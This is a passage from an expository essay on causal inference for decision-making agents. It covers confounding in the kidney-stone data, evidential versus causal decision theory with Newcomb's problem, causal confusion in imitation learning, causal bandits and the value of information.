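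The same 700 records support choosing A under one causal graph and B under another, and we can't determine which graph is right from the counts alone. We know that stone size comes before treatment because patients already have their stones when they arrive at the hospital.

Pearl and colleagues give a general test, the back-door criterion. Adjusting for a set of variables is enough if none of them is an effect of the action and together they block every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. The set need not include the common cause. In one of their examples, socioeconomic status affects both whether people take a drug and how much they weigh, and weight affects recovery. Adjusting for weight is enough even if the study didn't record socioeconomic status, because status affects recovery only through weight.

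### A confounder missing from the records

The figures of 83.3 and 77.9 per cent are right only if stone size is the sole confounder. *Sense and Sensitivity Analysis* (2020) describes the assumption of no unobserved confounding as "fundamentally untestable from observed data". Bottou suggests a plausible unobserved confounder here, the availability of an experienced surgeon, which could have influenced the choice of operation and surely influenced the result.

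Differences in surgeons' experience could account for all of A's adjusted advantage. Suppose that experienced surgeons succeed 20 percentage points more often than others, with either operation and either size of stone, and that for each size of stone they perform 70 per cent of the open operations (A) and 43 per cent of the keyhole ones (B). This 27-point difference in who operates would make A look 0.20 × 27 = 5.4 points better than B. That is A's whole adjusted advantage, so the two operations would be equally good. If the difference in who operates were larger, B would be better and the adjusting agent would have chosen wrongly.

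Small stones raise the success rate by about 19 points, and their share differs by 52 points between the two groups, so stone size shifts the comparison by about 10 points in B's favour. A hidden confounder about half as strong as stone size, but working in A's favour, could account for A's whole advantage. The effect of surgeons' experience would have to be large to do this, but that is possible.

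The same doubt applies to a third treatment, shockwave lithotripsy, which breaks up stones without an incision. Charig and colleagues reported that it was the cheapest option, at £1,789, and had a success rate of 92 per cent, but that rate is pooled. *Eliminating confounder-induced bias in the statistics of intervention* (2023) analyses 985 kidney-stone patients in several treatment groups and finds that stone size distorts the pooled comparisons, including the one that puts lithotripsy significantly ahead. An agent that adds lithotripsy to its action set must therefore estimate that treatment's causal effect too.

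### Why more records of the same kind don't help

The records also include too few patients to rule out chance. The adjusted advantage is 5.4 points, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. With a hundred times as many patients, the standard error would fall to about 0.34.

More records would not fix confounding. *Causal inference taking into account unobserved confounding* (2017) distinguishes sampling variation, which shrinks as the sample grows, from bias due to an omitted confounder, which does not. With more records, an agent that ignores stone size would estimate B's pooled lead of 4.6 points more precisely and wrongly become certain that B is the better treatment.

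Significance tests can become less useful as the sample grows. Suppose that A and B are equally effective, but confounding gives B a lead of 4.6 points. With 700 patients, a standard test would give a significant result about a third of the time. With 70,000, it would do so almost every time, so a positive result would no longer help distinguish a real effect from none. *The Certainty Bound* (2026) proves a general version of this for confounding that doesn't shrink as the sample grows. Looking at more variables may not solve the problem. *Asymptotic emergence of statistically supported false causal interpretation under unmeasured confounding* (Ramos, 2026) considers a search for causes when the true cause is unobserved but correlated stand-ins are available. More data make the associations with the stand-ins more certain but don't guarantee that the search finds the real causal structure.

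The economist Charles Manski showed in 1990 how little can be concluded from such data without assumptions about who gets which treatment. Nobody observed how the 350 patients who had B would have fared with A. If A would have failed in all of them, its success rate over all 700 patients would be 273/700, or 39 per cent. If A would have succeeded in all of them, the rate would be 89 per cent. The same reasoning gives a range of 41 to 91 per cent for B. A's advantage could therefore be anything from −52 to +48 percentage points, and data on a million more patients treated in the same pattern would not narrow that range.

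An effect is identifiable when the causal assumptions and the probabilities of the observed variables together allow only one value for it. The most reliable way to make an effect identifiable is to run an experiment. If a coin flip decides each patient's treatment, then stone size, the surgeon's experience and unrecorded factors cannot influence it. P(r | a) then equals P(r | do(a)) without adjustment, and more data do help. A trial with about 850 patients in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 points. Pearl and colleagues note that experiments have problems too, because participants drop out or don't take their assigned treatment. Many causes, such as the weather, cannot be randomised.

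Without an experiment, an agent can adjust for measured variables, as in the kidney example, or rely on other assumptions about the graph. Pearl and colleagues illustrate the second approach with invented data on smoking. An unobserved gene may cause both smoking and lung cancer, so no available adjustment satisfies the back-door criterion. But if smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the gene has no direct effect on tar, the agent can identify smoking's effect on cancer in two steps.

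In the invented data, half the people smoke. Tar is present in 95 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of non-smokers. It raises the cancer rate from 10 to 15 per cent among smokers and from 90 to 95 per cent among non-smokers. After adjusting for smoking, we get a cancer rate of 55 per cent with tar and 50 per cent without. The overall rate would therefore be 0.95 × 55 + 0.05 × 50 = 54.75 per cent if everyone were made to smoke and 50.25 per cent if nobody were. Smoking raises the risk by 4.5 percentage points, although the raw cancer rates are about 15 per cent for smokers and 90 per cent for non-smokers. If the gene also affected tar directly, this answer would be wrong, and we could not detect the error from the figures.

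### Evidential and causal decision theory

According to evidential decision theory, a rational agent should weigh outcomes by P(w | a), as in Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of an act. In Jeffrey's terms, the agent should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it was going to perform.

The agent that chose B from the pooled rates misapplied evidential decision theory. P(w | a) has to be the agent's own probability, based on everything it knows. An agent that has never seen the stone learns nothing about the stone's size from choosing a treatment, so its probability of success given A is 0.833, the adjusted figure. Evidential decision theory therefore recommends A as well. The theories give different recommendations only when the agent's choice is evidence for something the agent can't affect.

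Causal decision theory ignores evidence of that kind. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave an early statement of it in 1978, weigh each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent performed the act. David Lewis (1981) starts from "dependency hypotheses". Each one, K, is a complete account of how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what it does. The agent calculates an act's value under each K and averages, using its probabilities for the hypotheses before it acts:

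Σ_K P(K) · V(a, K)

If the hypotheses differ only in the size of the stone, this is the back-door formula, with utilities in place of success rates.

The best-known case where the theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take just the opaque box or both. A predictor has already filled the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that one, and has left it empty otherwise. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through a version with a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. Evidential decision theory gives:

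- opaque box only: 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000
- both boxes: 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000

In Newcomb's problem, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, as it would for any predictor that is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Causal decision theory treats the contents as already fixed. If p is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so causal decision theory recommends taking both.

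Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box leave with about three times as much on average. Gibbard and Harper reply that a predictor who pays people for irrational choices will make irrational people rich. Someone who takes both boxes and finds $1,000 could not have done better by choosing differently, because the opaque box was already empty. Evidential theorists can accept this and still prefer to be the kind of agent who gets the million.

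Both sides may agree about what to commit to in advance. If an agent can bind itself before the prediction, its commitment affects what the predictor does, so causal decision theory also recommends committing to one box. Cooper and colleagues add, however, that if the predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, no later commitment can affect the prediction.

They also examine how causal reasoning could lead to one-boxing. The predictor might work by simulating the agent, and the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the simulation. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. With an even chance of being either, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Even a chance of about one in a thousand of being the simulation would be enough, provided that a simulated agent cares about how much the real one gets. Cooper and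 colleagues extend the idea to predictors that don't literally run simulations, but show that it can fail when a small change in the agent's policy makes the prediction jump.

### A medical case and the tickle defence

Predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem are hard to find, so philosophers also use a medical case. Suppose, contrary to fact, that smoking is harmless, and that a gene causes both smoking and cancer. Half of the population has the gene. Of people with the gene, 80 per cent smoke and 50 per cent get cancer. Of people without it, 20 per cent smoke and 10 per cent get cancer. Smoking adds 10 units to the agent's utility, and cancer subtracts 100.

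A smoker has an 80 per cent chance of having the gene, so their cancer risk is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42. A non-smoker's risk is 0.18. Someone made to smoke or made to abstain has a risk of 0.30 in either case.

| | Using P(cancer \| act) | Using P(cancer \| do(act)) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 10 − 42 = −32 | 10 − 30 = −20 |
| Abstain | −18 | −30 |

Evidential decision theory appears to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Many people who take one box in Newcomb's problem find that hard to accept.

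The usual reply is the "tickle" defence, which Ellery Eells developed at length in 1982. The gene can only influence smoking through something like a craving, and the agent can feel whether it has one. Suppose that 90 per cent of people with the gene and 10 per cent of people without it have the craving, and that the craving raises the chance of smoking from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent. These figures reproduce the 80 and 20 per cent above. An agent who feels the craving has a 90 per cent chance of having the gene. Its cancer risk is 0.46, compared with 0.14 for an agent without the craving, and smoking changes neither risk. The expected utility of smoking is 10 units higher than that of not smoking in both cases, so evidential decision theory recommends smoking after all.

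This defence is the back-door adjustment again, with the agent's own desires as the variable to adjust for. Averaging 0.46 and 0.14 over the population gives the causal figure of 0.30. As with any such adjustment, the agent must observe a variable that blocks the path. An agent who can't tell whether it has the craving is back at 0.42 and 0.18. Lewis conceded that no conflict of this sort would arise for a fully rational agent who knew its own mind, but argued that decision theory should also serve people who don't know their own minds.

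Whether the defence works in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor knows. If the predictor relied on motives that the agent can also observe, the agent learns nothing more about the opaque box from its own choice, and evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. If the predictor can foresee the outcome of the deliberation better than the agent can, the choice is still evidence about what the box contains. Eells thought that an agent would learn enough about itself while deliberating to remove that evidence too, but this requires the agent to be very good at introspection.

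### Is an act an intervention?

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed a different explanation of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists. On their view, both maximise expected utility given the act, but they disagree about what kind of event an act is. Causal theorists treat a decision as an intervention, which stops the agent's genes and character from influencing what it does, while evidential theorists treat it as an event that those causes produce. If they are right, the dispute is partly factual.

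In the smoking case, suppose that a share λ of decisions like the agent's are interventions and the rest arise in the usual way, and that half of the people in each group smoke. The gap in cancer risk between smokers and abstainers is then 0.24 × (1 − λ). An evidential agent should smoke if this gap lowers its expected utility by less than 10 units, which happens when λ exceeds about 58 per cent. Researchers could in principle estimate λ by checking whether smoking is still correlated with the gene among people who think carefully about whether to smoke.

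Their account fits Newcomb's problem less well. A person may take both boxes while fully believing that her character caused the choice and that the predictor foresaw it. Lewis's formula is compatible with this belief, since it uses her probabilities for what depends on her act, not for what her act depends on. Two people can thus agree on every causal fact and still choose differently because they disagree about what is rational. Researchers who model agents with causal graphs also let decisions have causes. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat a decision as a random variable that can be influenced and predicted, as long as it could go more than one way.

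### Imitators that copy the wrong cause

An agent can also learn by copying an expert, without working out the effects of its actions. De Haan and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that giving such an agent more input can make it perform worse. In one example from the paper, a car learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the recordings show a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, the car may learn to brake whenever the light is on.

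Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and the driver starts or stops braking ten times. A learner that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame matches the driver in 990 of them. On the road it never brakes, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A learner that can't see the light has to watch for pedestrians. It may match the recording less often, but it stops when someone steps into the road.

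De Haan and colleagues tested this in simulated control tasks and Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's inputs. Imitators with this added input generally earned less reward than those without it. To remedy this, the researchers trained a single network to work with many different subsets of its inputs. They then found which subset to use by experiment, either letting the network act and observing the reward or asking the expert about selected situations.

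*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer and colleagues, 2021) disputed this diagnosis and argued that the problem is covariate shift, where a learner meets different situations in use from those in its training data. The learner's own actions determine its next inputs, so an indicator that was reliable while the expert drove stops being reliable. On this account, the learner needs practice in the situations it creates, and may not need to find the causal graph. Under both explanations, a low error on the expert's recordings does not guarantee good driving, and recording more of the expert's driving may not help.

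*Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies the difference between conditioning and intervening to imitation, in models that learn to continue sequences of actions and observations. For example, an expert might know which of two boxes contains a prize and always open that one. A model trained on the expert's record learns that the opened box always contains the prize. When it has to act without the expert's knowledge, it opens a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance is one half. It makes this error because it treats its own action as evidence of what an expert knew. To avoid the error, the model has to treat its past actions as interventions and update its beliefs only on what it observes afterwards.

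An agent trained only on records of other agents can still learn how to discover causes through its own experiments. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained imitators on records of an expert that first experimented to find out which variables mattered and then used what it had found. When allowed to act, the imitators could experiment on causal structures absent from their training data and use the results. They still had to carry out the experiments to learn the effects in a new case.

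## Deciding which variables to act on

The doctor in the kidney-stone case could set only one variable, the treatment. Many agents can act on several variables and must also decide which ones to leave alone. With n binary variables, an agent can set each one to 0, set it to 1 or leave it, so it has 3ⁿ possible interventions, or 59,049 for ten variables. Assessing each of these with 100 trials would take about 5.9 million trials. A causal graph can rule out many of the interventions before the first trial.

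### When setting everything is a mistake

Suppose Z and U are fair coins that land on 0 or 1, and the agent can neither see nor set U. Write ⊕ for "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The other variables are

X = Z ⊕ U

Y = X ⊕ U

The agent wants Y = 1 and can set Z, X, both or neither.

| Intervention | P(Y = 1) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.5 |
| Z = 1 | 1 |
| Z = 0 | 0 |
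| X = 0 or X = 1 | 0.5 |
| both Z and X, to any values | 0.5 |

U affects Y directly and also through X. These two effects cancel, so Y always equals Z if the agent doesn't set X. Setting X removes the arrow from U to X, so nothing cancels U's direct effect and Y becomes a coin toss. Setting Z as well doesn't help, because Z affects Y only through X.

An agent that always sets every variable it can has four actions, each with an expected utility of 0.5. Its regret is 0.5 per round however long it experiments, because its action set doesn't contain the best action. That action sets only Z, since X has to respond to U and can't if the agent fixes it.

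### Pruning the list with a graph

*Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) treats the choice of which variables to act on as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions ("arms") with unknown average rewards. The agent knows the causal graph, including which variables share a hidden cause, but not the underlying functions or probabilities.

The agent can shorten its list of interventions in two steps. The first removes redundant interventions. A set of variables is a minimal intervention set if the graph doesn't guarantee that setting only some of them would give the same expected reward. {Z, X} is not minimal, because Z has no effect once the agent has set X. This leaves {Z}, {X} and the empty set, which means doing nothing.

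The second step removes sets that can't be best. A minimal set is possibly optimal if its best setting beats the best settings of all the other minimal sets for at least one choice of functions and probabilities that fits the graph. In the example:

- Doing nothing fails this test. Z then varies at random, and the average result over its values can't be better than the result of its best value.
- {Z} passes, as the functions above show.
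- {X} passes because the functions might have been different. If Y were X + U, setting X to 1 would give an average of 1.5, while setting Z either way would give 1.

The agent therefore has four interventions to test instead of nine. The number depends on where the hidden causes are. For the same chain, Z → X → Y, it varies as follows:

| Pairs that share a hidden cause | Sets worth trying | Interventions to test |
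|---|---|---|
| none | {X} | 2 |
| Z and Y | {X}, nothing | 3 |
| X and Y | {X}, {Z} | 4 |
| Z and Y; X and Y | {X}, {Z}, nothing | 5 |

In the second row, doing nothing can be best. If Z = 1 − U, X = Z and Y = X ⊕ U, then Y is always 1 when the agent does nothing, and setting either X or Z lowers Y's average to 0.5. If the reward shares no hidden cause with any variable that affects it, the only intervention worth trying is to set all of the reward's direct causes together.

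For larger graphs, the procedure is:

1. Start a group containing only the reward variable.
2. Add every variable that shares a hidden cause with a member of the group, and every variable through which the new members affect the reward. Repeat until the group stops growing.
3. Take the direct causes of the group that lie outside it. They form a possibly optimal set.

To find the other sets, the agent removes the arrows into some variables, as an intervention would, and repeats the procedure. In the example, the group starts as {Y} and grows to {X, Y}, which makes Z the outside cause. After the agent removes the arrows into X, the group stays at {Y} and the outside cause is X. Lee and Bareinboim prove that this method finds every possibly optimal set and no others. They also give an algorithm that avoids checking every subset. On one graph with five variables besides the reward, it checked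 four cases instead of 32.

They tested the method on three simulated problems, running each 300 times. The table lists the number of interventions the agent considered, followed by its cumulative regret (its regret added up over all rounds).

| Interventions considered | Four variables, no hidden common causes (1,000 rounds) | Z → X → Y, hidden cause of X and Y (1,000 rounds) | Five variables, two hidden common causes (10,000 rounds) |
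|---|---|---|---|
| Possibly optimal sets | 4; 3.0 | 4; 16.1 | 16; 91.4 |
| All minimal sets | 49; 48.0 | 5; 21.4 | 75; 472.4 |
| Every intervention | 81; 72 | 9; 42.9 | 243; 1,469.0 |
| Set everything | 16; 12 | 4; 272.1 | 32; 2,784.8 |

In the first problem, regret equals the number of non-optimal interventions on the list. The best intervention never fails, so the learning rule drops any other intervention after its first failure. An intervention that fails with probability q adds q to expected regret per trial and lasts 1/q trials on average, so it adds one unit of regret whatever q is. Including a useless action on the list therefore increases regret, even for an agent that soon finds the best one.

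In the second problem, the agent that sets every variable never finds the best action, which is to set only Z to 0. That action succeeds 77.3 per cent of the time, while no intervention that sets both variables succeeds more than 50.7 per cent of the time. The agent therefore loses about 0.27 per round, however many trials it runs. The agent that considers every intervention eventually finds the best action. In the third problem, it chose the best action 85 per cent of the time after 10,000 rounds, compared with 99 per cent for the agent with the pruned list.

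### Learning about one action from another

A graph can also let the agent learn about several actions from a single trial. *Causal Bandits* (Lattimore, Lattimore and Reid, 2016) gives the example of a farmer whose crop depends only on temperature, a soil nutrient and moisture. Each season she can control at most one of these, and she sees the values of the others at harvest. She wants to know which single intervention gives the best yield.

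Suppose each factor is naturally high half the time and low half the time, independently of the others. If the farmer splits 100 seasons among her six interventions, she gets about 17 seasons of each. If she just watches for 100 seasons, she sees about 50 with high temperatures and 50 with low, and the same seasons also give her about 50 at each level of rainfall and of the nutrient. With 50 factors instead of three, splitting the seasons would give her one season per intervention, but watching would still give her about 50 at each level of every factor.

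Watching works here because there is no confounder, so P(Y | X = x) equals P(Y | do(X = x)). But it provides few examples of rare values. If only one season in 50 is dry, 100 seasons will include about two dry ones, and the farmer has to create more with rain covers. The algorithm therefore spends half its trials watching and the other half setting variables to values that have rarely occurred naturally.

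The difficulty of the problem depends on a number m, the smallest whole number (at least 2) such that no more than m factors have a value with probability below 1/m. If all N factors are evenly balanced, m is 2. If every factor is always stuck at one value, m is N. After T trials the agent recommends an action, and the regret of that action is

- at most of order √(m/T), apart from a logarithmic factor, with the graph
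- at least of order √(N/T) in the worst case, for standard methods that ignore the graph.

With N = 50 and m = 2, knowing the graph cuts regret to about a fifth, or gives the same regret with a twenty-fifth of the trials, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lattimore and colleagues prove that no strategy can improve on √(m/T) in the worst case. In their simulations, the advantage disappeared as m approached N, and a standard method then did better. Their algorithm doesn't use the rewards observed so far to choose its next action, whereas the standard method drops poor actions as it runs.

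In other graphs, the agent can learn about one intervention by trying another. Suppose a trial leaves the reward's direct causes in a state that is twice as likely under action a as under the mix of actions the agent has been trying. The agent then counts that trial double when estimating the value of a. It has to know in advance how every action affects the reward's direct causes to calculate these weights.

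Varıcı, Shanmugam and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Bandits for Linear Structural Equation Models*, note that most causal bandit algorithms assume the agent already knows the probability distribution that each possible intervention would produce. If the agent can either intervene on each of N variables or leave it alone, there are 2ᴺ such distributions, which is more than a million for 20 variables. Varıcı and colleagues avoid the assumption by requiring all the causal relationships to be linear. *Best Arm Identification with Unknown Post-Action Context Distribution* (2026) avoids it by estimating both the effect of each action on an intermediate variable and the reward for each value of that variable. This works even if a hidden cause affects both the action variable and the reward, as long as the agent's action affects the reward only through the intermediate variable.

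### Acting against one's inclination

The farmer sees the other variables only after she has acted. An agent may also have useful evidence before it acts, namely what it was about to do. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with an invented casino that has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Which machine a gambler is drawn to depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. The casino has noticed this and sets the payout rates accordingly, but the gamblers haven't noticed. In the table, an asterisk marks the machine the gambler is drawn to. The four situations are equally likely.

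| | Sober, lights off | Sober, lights blinking | Drunk, lights off | Drunk, lights blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.10* | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20* |
| M2 | 0.50 | 0.10* | 0.20* | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. When an inspector assigns people to machines at random, they win 30 per cent of the time on both, which is the legal minimum. A standard bandit algorithm learns the inspector's figures and so treats the machines as equally good. But a gambler who notices which machine they were about to play, and plays the other one, wins 45 per cent of the time. Even someone who could see the gambler's condition and the lights couldn't do better, since the other machine pays more in all four combinations of the two.

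We can calculate this 45 per cent without watching anyone switch. Half of the people the inspector assigns to M1 would have chosen it anyway, and they win 15 per cent of the time. If s is the win rate of the other half, then

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × s

so s = 0.45. The randomised trial and the records of ordinary play together give the answer, but neither is enough alone. With three or more machines, this equation has more than one unknown. The agent then has to note its inclination each time, choose at random and compare results separately for each inclination.

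The general rule is to choose the action with the highest expected reward given the inclination. The action set stays the same, but the agent can now consider the policies "follow the inclination" and "go against it" as well as "always M1" and "always M2". Noticing an inclination here gives the agent evidence it can use, whereas in the smoking case, noticing a craving meant that the agent's choice carried no further evidence about the gene.

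In simulations of 1,000 rounds by Bareinboim and colleagues, a standard learning rule had an average cumulative regret of 150.5. This fell to 11.0 when the rule took the inclination into account, and to 0.9 when it also started with the records of ordinary play. They also tested payouts for which M1 wins more often in ordinary play (0.40 against 0.15) and M2 wins more often in randomised play (0.375 against 0.35). The best policy is again to go against every inclination, which wins 45 per cent of the time. The regrets, in the same order, were 83.6, 13.4 and 4.7.

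*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that an artificial agent usually has no inclinations it can't explain. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learning agent with access to the program will probably know what causes its decisions. It could then condition on those inputs directly, and the inclination would add no information. Conditioning on an inclination seems more useful when a machine advises a person, whose first choice may reflect something the machine can't observe. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between autonomy and optimality, because a fully autonomous system that discards human input may perform worse. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) raises a practical objection from medicine, where overruling a patient's or doctor's decision is often impossible or unethical. The best policy given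 someone's inclination may therefore be unusable in practice.

### Revising the causal model

So far, the agent's graph has been correct. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) models an agent that may be wrong about what causes what. Each action consists of an intervention and a set of variables to observe afterwards. The agent assigns probabilities to possible causal models and updates them by Bayes' rule. If it observes something that all its current models rule out, it switches to fallback beliefs. It values an action for its immediate utility and for what the observation will allow it to do later.

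A steady state is a combination of beliefs and an action where the action is optimal given the beliefs, and its results don't change them. Halpern and colleagues prove two results for worlds without chance. First, in a steady state, the agent's action also maximises its immediate expected utility, so it has stopped sacrificing utility to experiment. Second, the agent always reaches a steady state, as long as the true model is among those it could fall back on. This is because its beliefs change only when it rules out at least one model, and the number of models is finite.

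Beliefs in a steady state can still be false. In one example, a tribe prays every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. Under the tribe's model, praying is worth 9 and not praying is worth 0. The sun rises after every prayer, as both the tribe's model and the true one predict, so the tribe never learns that the sun would rise without prayer.

A colonial governor with an equally mistaken model does learn. He offers a bounty for dead cobras, expecting a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it. People start breeding cobras, some escape, and the actual utility is −5. None of his models can explain this, so he adopts the true model and withdraws the bounty. He learns more than the tribe only because his error led him to take an action whose result revealed the error.

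When outcomes are random, the agent's behavior may never settle. Suppose it can press a left or a right button. It considers two models, one in which the right button wins 75 percent of the time and the left 50 percent, and another with the percentages reversed. In fact, both buttons win 50 percent of the time. Each win on the right multiplies the odds of the first model by 1.5, and each loss halves them, so one of each multiplies them by 0.75. Odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the first model fall to even after about 15 presses. The agent then comes to prefer the left button, but pressing it shifts the odds back toward the first model in the same way, so the agent keeps switching between the buttons forever.

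This does the agent no harm, because the buttons are equally good. But suppose we add a third button that the agent knows wins 60 per cent of the time. Whatever probabilities the agent gives its two models, it expects one of the first two buttons to win at least 62.5 per cent of the time. It will therefore never press the third button, and will lose 0.1 per round as a result.

Halpern and colleagues also consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete. It assigns each action a probability of producing something inexplicable, and assigns a value to being surprised. A tribe that valued surprise enough would skip a prayer. The probability and the value are hard to choose because they concern possibilities the agent can't describe.

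### When the graph is wrong or unknown

An agent that prunes its actions with the wrong graph can get stuck in the same way as the tribe. Suppose the agent in the first example doesn't know that U exists. Its graph is a chain from Z to X to Y, so it considers only interventions on X. Y is 1 in half of the trials whatever X is, which is consistent with X happening to have no effect. The agent never sets Z alone, so it never sees the result that would show its graph is wrong.

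Wrongly including a hidden cause does much less harm than leaving out a real one. If the true graph is a plain chain but the agent allows for hidden causes everywhere, it tests five interventions instead of two, and the best one is still among them. An agent that isn't sure whether a hidden cause exists should therefore include it.

The agent could try to learn the graph as it goes. *Causal Bandits with Unknown Graph Structure* (2021) does this under several assumptions, including that all common causes are visible and that variables are independent only where the graph requires it (faithfulness). The example with Z and X violates both of these. U is hidden, and X and Y are statistically independent even though X affects Y, so a method that relies on faithfulness could wrongly omit the arrow between them. *Linear Causal Bandits* (2024) handles unknown graphs with regret close to the theoretical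 minimum, but only for linear relationships, so it doesn't cover this example either.

Learning the whole graph may also waste trials. *Graph Learning Is Suboptimal in Causal Bandits* (2025) argues that it does when the agent doesn't know which variables directly affect the reward. In the first example, an agent that sets Z to 1 and gets Y = 1 every time has no practical reason to find out how X works. But the paper assumes there are no unobserved variables, so its results don't cover cases like this one.

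*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) extends the pruning method to agents that know only part of the graph. Observational data usually fit several graphs, as the kidney-stone records did. The paper's algorithm finds sets that are possibly optimal in at least one of those graphs, so an agent that knows less may have to test more interventions. The theory is still being revised, and the paper corrects some of the statements, algorithms and proofs in Park and Lee's earlier work.

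Park and Lee also use data from other environments to set limits on what each action could achieve in the new one. If records from another hospital imply that treatment A will succeed at least 60 per cent of the time here and treatment B at most 50 per cent, the agent can drop B without trying it. Their regret guarantee requires these limits to be valid. If B would succeed 70 per cent of the time and A only 60, the agent has dropped its best action and will run no trials that could reveal the mistake.

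## What information is worth to an agent with few or many actions

The agents in the bandit problems gained information by trying actions that earned less than the best action would have. How much an agent should be willing to give up for information depends on what it could do with the information, and so on its action set. Suppose Savage's cook, who gives the sixth egg a 0.8 chance of being good, can find out for certain whether it is good before he acts. If he can either break the egg into the bowl or throw it away, he will break a good egg into the bowl (utility 10) and throw a rotten one away (utility 7).

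| Action set | Without looking | After looking | Worth of looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| {bowl} | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| {bowl, throw away} | 8.0 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| {bowl, saucer, throw away} | 8.4 | 9.4 | 1.0 |

If a cook can only break the egg into the bowl, checking it first is worth nothing, because he will do the same thing whatever he learns. If he can also throw the egg away, checking is useful because it can change what he does. Adding the saucer as a third option lowers the value of checking by 0.4, because the saucer helps a cook who hasn't checked, while one who has checked never uses it.

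Breaking the egg into a saucer lets the cook see whether it is good and then do what an informed cook would have done, but it leaves him a saucer to wash. The saucer's utilities, 9 and 6, are therefore each one less than the informed cook's 10 and 7. A free look at the egg beforehand would only save him the washing-up, so it is worth exactly 1 at any belief for which he would otherwise use the saucer, that is, for any P(good) between 1/4 and 6/7. Without a saucer, the look would be worth up to 2.5.

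The saucer can also make poor information more valuable. Suppose the cook can test the egg by smelling it, which is right 74 per cent of the time for good and rotten eggs alike, or by holding it up to a lamp, which is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Source | Worth with {bowl, throw away} | Worth with the saucer added |
|---|---|---|
| Smell | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Lamp | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Certainty | 1.40 | 1.00 |

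A bad smell lowers the chance that the egg is good from 0.8 to 0.58. Throwing the egg away is then only slightly better than breaking it into the bowl, so a cook without a saucer gains little from the warning. When doubt is moderate, as it is here, breaking the egg into a saucer is much better than either.

### Why free information can't hurt an ideal agent

Looking never has negative value in these tables. The statistician I. J. Good published the standard proof of this in 1967. Let e_k be the possible results of an observation, and EU(a | e_k) the expected utility of action a after result e_k. Then

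Σ_k P(e_k) · max_a EU(a | e_k) ≥ max_a Σ_k P(e_k) · EU(a | e_k)

On the left, the agent looks first and picks the best action for each result. On the right, it doesn't look, so it picks one action for all results. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still take the action it would have taken without looking. The left side is larger if some result that might occur would make the agent strictly prefer a different action.

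The guarantee applies to the average over results. A cook who learns that the egg is rotten gets 7, though he had expected 8.4.

Good had several forerunners. Ramsey proved that free information is worth having in expectation in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), a note published sixty years after his death. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) finds a version of the argument in a neglected 1931 paper. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to evidence that shifts an agent's probabilities without making anything certain. Suppose a glance at the egg in poor light will move the cook's probability to 0.95 with probability 2/3 or to 0.5 with probability 1/3. These average to his current 0.8, as they should if he has no reason to expect the glance to mislead him. He uses the bowl in the first case and the saucer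 in the second, and his expected utility rises from 8.4 to about 8.83.

The theorem holds only if the observation costs nothing and the agent updates its beliefs correctly and then maximises expected utility. Wheeler reports the traditional Bayesian view that all supposed exceptions involve a hidden cost of learning. The saucer example would be one such supposed exception if we treated the inspection as free and ignored the work of washing the saucer.

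The post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Newcomb's problem provides a counterexample if the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. After looking, even an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes, since only the extra $1,000 is still at stake. With a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time, an evidential agent expects $251,000 if it looks, and $750,000 if it doesn't look and takes only the opaque box. It would therefore pay up to $499,000 to avoid a free look. Looking doesn't change what is in the box, but for this agent, deciding to look is evidence that the box is empty. Good's proof assumes that the decision to look provides no such evidence. If we counted every such loss as a hidden cost of looking, the theorem would be true by definition. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes either way, so the look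 is worth nothing to that agent.

The theorem applies to capability only if the agent is also right about how reliable its source is. Suppose the cook completely trusts a test that labels one egg in five "rotten" at random. He uses the bowl for the eggs that pass and throws the rest away, which gives him an expected utility of 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.2 = 7.64. He would have got 8.4 by ignoring the test and using the saucer.

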